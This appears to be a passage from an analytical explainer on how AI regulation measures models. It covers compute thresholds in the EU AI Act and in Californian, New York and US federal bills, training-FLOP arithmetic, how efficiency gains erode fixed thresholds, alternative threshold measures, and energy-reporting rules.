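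Prices can also move for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Shrinking profit margins may explain why the cost of a given AIME score fell 11.7× a year across all the best-value models but only 4.7× among open ones. If margins stopped shrinking now and costs kept falling at 4.7× a year, a three-year forecast at 11.7× would overstate the fall by a factor of about 15. A chip shortage would push prices up. Tokens from large models could then become more expensive for a year or two while production costs kept falling, and a forecaster who watched only prices would conclude that progress had stopped.

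## Which quantity should a regulatory threshold use?

Training computation is the most practical quantity for deciding which AI models regulators should examine first, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It is a poor basis for deciding what the developer must do next, since models trained with the same computation can have very different abilities. The EU, California and New York all set their main threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A bill in the US Congress would instead ban AI systems that have certain abilities.

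### The lines in December 2026

| Law or bill | Status | Models covered | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 training FLOP | The Commission can designate other models |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 training operations | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 training operations | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
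| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | US Senate bill | More than 10^26 training operations | A rule could change the definition |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | US bill | Superintelligence, or any of six "precursor" traits | Pause on other advanced AI |

The current text of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk" unless the provider shows that it is an exception. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk after considering its parameters, training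 data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The Digital Omnibus left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. This amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The Commission can change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

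California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also have a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

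As first signed, New York's RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It instead covers the same models as California's law and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. The maximum penalty for a first violation also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

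The Senate's risk evaluation bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would instead ban superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban any system with one of six precursor traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others listed in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) are helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying its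 own functions. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

### A total for each model

Training FLOP isn't an efficiency measure, because it has no denominator. It is the total number of operations that went into one model. For most language models, a good approximation is

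training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to process the token and about 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

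At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 cost about $140 million. Training in 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the cost without changing the number of operations. The EU rule counts only floating-point operations, so integer arithmetic may be a gap. New York's law also counts integer operations, according to the definition in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

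### How efficiency gains erode a fixed line

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, in line with the older estimate of algorithmic progress, and a dollar buys 49% more computation each year. The table applies these rates to the capability of a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for that capability | Cost of the training run | A new 10^25 model matches a model that today takes |
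|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | $14 million | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $3.1 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $700,000 | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $160,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

If the computation needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, then in three years developers could match a model at today's EU threshold with 27 times less computation. A model trained with the EU's threshold amount would by then be more capable than one at California's threshold is today. If the computation needed falls faster than 3× a year, as newer data suggest, the capability attainable below a fixed threshold will also rise faster.

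A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year, because training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator who never changes the threshold will therefore have more models to check and will still miss a growing number of models with any given ability.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model that can do one specific dangerous thing has to fall as fast as the computation needed for it, and will soon cover developers with very small budgets. A threshold meant to monitor the most capable models, whose dangers nobody has measured yet, should rise with the largest training runs. If those keep growing 5× a year, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^27 in three years, about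 3,400 times the computation then needed to match today's 10^25 model. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, which differ in much the same way as fixed-capability cost and frontier cost.

### Capability that the count misses

A finished model can do more when users pay for a larger token budget, as McFadyen and colleagues found, but its training FLOP stays the same.

Lawmakers couldn't fix this by adding the computation from use to the training total. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, an attempt of 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, ignoring the extra arithmetic for long texts. That is a five-millionth of 10^25 FLOP, so the attempt could turn failure into success at a dangerous task while barely changing the total. Ordinary use would quickly raise the total, even if every request were harmless. At a trillion tokens a day, the same model would use another 10^25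 FLOP every 50 days.

Training after the main stage causes a similar problem. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that this later training can improve a model by as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total computation, and at most 14% in the language models they knew of. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 or more, while its official total rose to only 1.14 × 10^25.

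Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main stage of training, since many downstream developers fine-tune the same model and would have to recalculate the total each time. The AI Act's recitals instead include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler's advice dates from 2024, before developers started to use much more computation to teach models to reason, so leaving out the later stages would probably miss more computation now.

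The compute behind a distilled model is harder to count. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller one. Writing the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the EU's threshold, but the smaller model may gain much of what the larger one learned from a far bigger training run. A law could also count the larger model's training, but then almost any model trained on AI-written text would exceed the threshold. The first version of New York's law had a separate rule for distilled models whose computation cost more than $5 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes. The final version follows California's definition instead.

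The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker raised several of these objections in 2024. She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Toby Ord argues that the effect on governance depends on where developers use the extra computation. If they use it to answer customers' requests, he expects it to derail regulation based on thresholds for training computation. He also expects it to make the first human-level systems expensive to run, which would limit their initial impact. If developers use it inside training, for example to produce better training data, the consequences are less clear, though AI systems might improve themselves faster.

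### The case for counting training FLOP anyway

Heim and Koessler accept many of these limits and still consider training computation the best first filter. It correlates with capability, and developers can estimate it before training and calculate it easily afterwards. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. It is hard to evade because using less computation with the same methods normally produces a weaker model. Since large amounts of computation are expensive, a high threshold does not affect small developers.

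They criticise Hooker for overlooking the purpose of a threshold, which in their view is to trigger notification and testing. They think the test results should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. They found that the EU's law and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, mostly used thresholds this way. They also expected the link between computation and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

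This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, because their developers only have to do some paperwork and tests. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them.

A better reply to that problem is that a new capability usually appears first in a model with a large training run. Regulators can find it there before smaller models catch up, and the time they have is

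years of warning = log(FLOP of the first model ÷ threshold) ÷ log(annual factor)

If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is the first to show a dangerous ability and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, regulators have some time before models below the threshold can show it too. They have about two years if the compute required falls 3× a year, and about ten months if it falls 16× a year. This warning helps only if regulators test for the ability and can act on the result. It fails if a developer finds a method that needs much less compute first, or if the ability appears only at compute budgets that nobody tried.

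### How the alternatives compare

A good threshold quantity would be hard to manipulate, closely tied to risk, and known before a model can do harm, but no candidate does well on all three.

| Quantity | When it is known | Easiest way around it | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Before training | Distil a larger model | Moderate, and weakening |
| Computation during use | After release | Split the work between accounts or providers | Weak for total traffic, stronger for a single task |
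| Benchmark score | After training | Test the model at low effort | Moderate |
| Success on dangerous tasks at a stated budget | After training | Test with poor agent software | Strong |
| Developer's spending | Roughly, before training | Use cheap internal prices for chips | Weak, and changes with prices |
| Number of users | After release | Don't require registration | Shows reach, not ability |

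A legal limit based on benchmark scores would give developers a reason to score low, whereas they want high scores when advertising. They could run the model at low effort, stop it early or leave out useful tools. These choices would lower scores, while the contamination described earlier raises them, and a regulator who relied on published results could face both problems at once. A saturated benchmark would also be useless as a threshold.

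**Dangerous tasks at a stated budget.** The choice of denominator can decide which models the law covers. Suppose a regulator covers models that succeed in at least half of their attempts to break into simulated computer networks. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts, at $10 per attempt, would not be covered. But an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, so each success costs an average of $200. If the model can only ever break into the same 5% of networks, retrying against one network won't help, but an attacker who would accept any victim can try different networks and still pay an average of $200 per success.

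A limit on cost per completed task would cover this model. The measure works less well when an attacker can't tell success from failure. For example, finding out whether a weapon design works may require tests that cost far more than the tokens.

The result also depends on the budget. A test that stops at $100 per attempt is weak evidence about what an attacker with $1 million could do, so regulators need results at several budgets, reported with the same details as any other cost-per-task figure. They could also use these results to forecast when a dangerous task will become affordable to more attackers. If the task first costs $1 million per success and the cost falls by a factor of 5–10 each year, some model will do it for $10,000 after two to three years.

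The precursor traits in the Sanders and Casar bill are close to this kind of test, but the traits quoted by Reason and Roll Call don't include a budget or a success rate. That makes "the capacity to automate" AI research hard to judge. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a 1.5% speedup for up to $10,000 in METR's speedrun. One reader could call that automated research, and another could say that people would have achieved more with the same money.

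Reason, which opposes the bill, points out that its sponsors have said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the bill would ban existing systems. Some supporters may want that, since the bill also pauses advanced development. But a vague threshold is a more serious problem in a law that carries prison sentences than in one that requires notification.

A regulatory threshold could be based on spending, which developers can budget for and auditors can check in the accounts. However, the same training run costs different companies different amounts. A $100 million threshold would cover the $140 million run on rented H100s, but a company that made its own chips could do the same run for much less. A fixed dollar threshold also allows more computation as prices fall. At the assumed rental price, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations today. If computation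 per dollar grows 49% a year, it would buy 2.4 × 10^26 in three years.

In New York's original double test, the threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore have been the stricter condition at first, but the $100 million cost threshold would later have become stricter. This change would have kept the law focused on rich developers, but the law would have exempted increasingly capable models each year.

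The number of users is a reasonable measure of how many people a biased or unreliable model would affect, but a poor measure of rare, catastrophic harm, which a single user could cause. It also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training computation with the number of users to find the most widely used models, and with capability tests to find the most capable ones.

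### Regulating developers instead of models

Another proposal, made by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, is to regulate companies instead of individual models, because many risks come from how a company works and not from the properties of one model. They suggested using a developer's total spending on AI research to decide whom the law covers. Such rules could cover security, internal use of unreleased models and how staff handle warnings. They would also avoid arguments about which fine-tuned version counts as a new model.

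California and New York combine a revenue threshold with a compute threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue have heavier duties, but only if they have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company with $10 billion in revenue that reached the same capability with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under either law. Adding a revenue threshold therefore doesn't stop the compute threshold from becoming less effective as training becomes more efficient.

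A revenue threshold can also miss a risky developer. Suppose a new company raises $5 billion, trains a model using 10^27 operations and sells nothing. In California, it would have to publish the basic transparency report but would be exempt from the heavier duties. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, the company could remain exempt for months after a successful launch. A threshold based on total research spending would cover it sooner, but regulators would have to decide what counts as AI research.

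Regulating developers works best where a few large companies do most of the dangerous work. It works badly once a small team can match an old frontier model for $160,000, as in the erosion example, because any threshold based on company size that covered the team would also cover thousands of ordinary firms. The law would then have to regulate the dangerous use itself, or access to the materials it requires.

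For now, I think the evidence favours first using training FLOP to decide who must notify a regulator, and then using tests at several budgets to decide which safeguards a model needs. Neither measure captures internal use well, but duties on the developer can cover it.

### Energy rules

Energy rules are meant to inform buyers, grid planners and the public about electricity use, so they need different quantities from rules about dangerous models. Grid planners need to know total electricity use, while buyers need to know the energy used for each useful task.

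The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document "known or estimated energy consumption". Authorities can request the document, but it isn't public, and most open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The figure is a total per model, again with no denominator. A provider that doesn't know the energy used may estimate it from the computation, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. For 10^25 operations on H100s, the chip's peak efficiency implies about 2 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Assuming 40% of peak speed at full rated power gives 4.9 GWh, and scaling that up by Google's ratio to include the rest of the data centre gives 8.5 GWh. The Commission has the power to prescribe a method that would make such figures comparable.

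The Act lists energy among the details of a model's development, which suggests that it means training energy. That figure alone can mislead a buyer. Suppose one model takes 10 GWh to train and 0.3 watt-hours per reply, and another takes 20 GWh and 0.2 watt-hours. At a billion replies a day, the second model will have used less energy in total after more than 100 days, even though it took twice as much to train.

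The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, partly fills this gap. Its documentation form includes a field for the computation a model uses on a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The denominator in that example is effectively the token. The reported figure for a model with 20 billion active parameters would be a third of the figure for one with 60 billion. But if the smaller model generated four times as many tokens to answer the same questions, it would need a third more computation than the larger one. Counting operations also leaves out the energy used to read memory, and providers can choose different tasks and hardware.

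Data-centre reporting uses yet another denominator. Under EU rules, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use every year, along with indicators such as power usage effectiveness:

power usage effectiveness = energy used by the whole site ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A lower ratio means less overhead relative to computing energy, but it doesn't measure how much work the computers do. Suppose a site uses 100 GWh for computing and 20 GWh for cooling and other overhead, a ratio of 1.2. New servers do the same work with 50 GWh, and overhead falls to 14 GWh. The site now uses 64 GWh instead of 120, but its ratio has risen to 1.28. A regulator who set a limit of 1.25 would penalise the site for using less energy. Operators also report total energy use in gigawatt-hours, which is the better figure for planning the grid.

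AI Energy Score, a voluntary label, gives a model up to five stars based on how much energy its chips use per query compared with other models on the same kind of task. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but it doesn't account for wrong answers. If one model uses 1 watt-hour per query and is right 40% of the time, it uses 2.5 watt-hours per correct answer. A model that uses 2 watt-hours per query and is right 90% of the time uses about 2.2, yet it would look half as efficient on the label.

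Because the label uses a batch size of one, it can also rank models incorrectly for a busy server. For one user, the Qwen mixture-of-experts model described earlier reads about 17 GB of parameters per token, compared with 70 GB for the dense model. With 50 simultaneous users, it may read up to 8 GB per token for each user, compared with 1.4 GB for the dense model.
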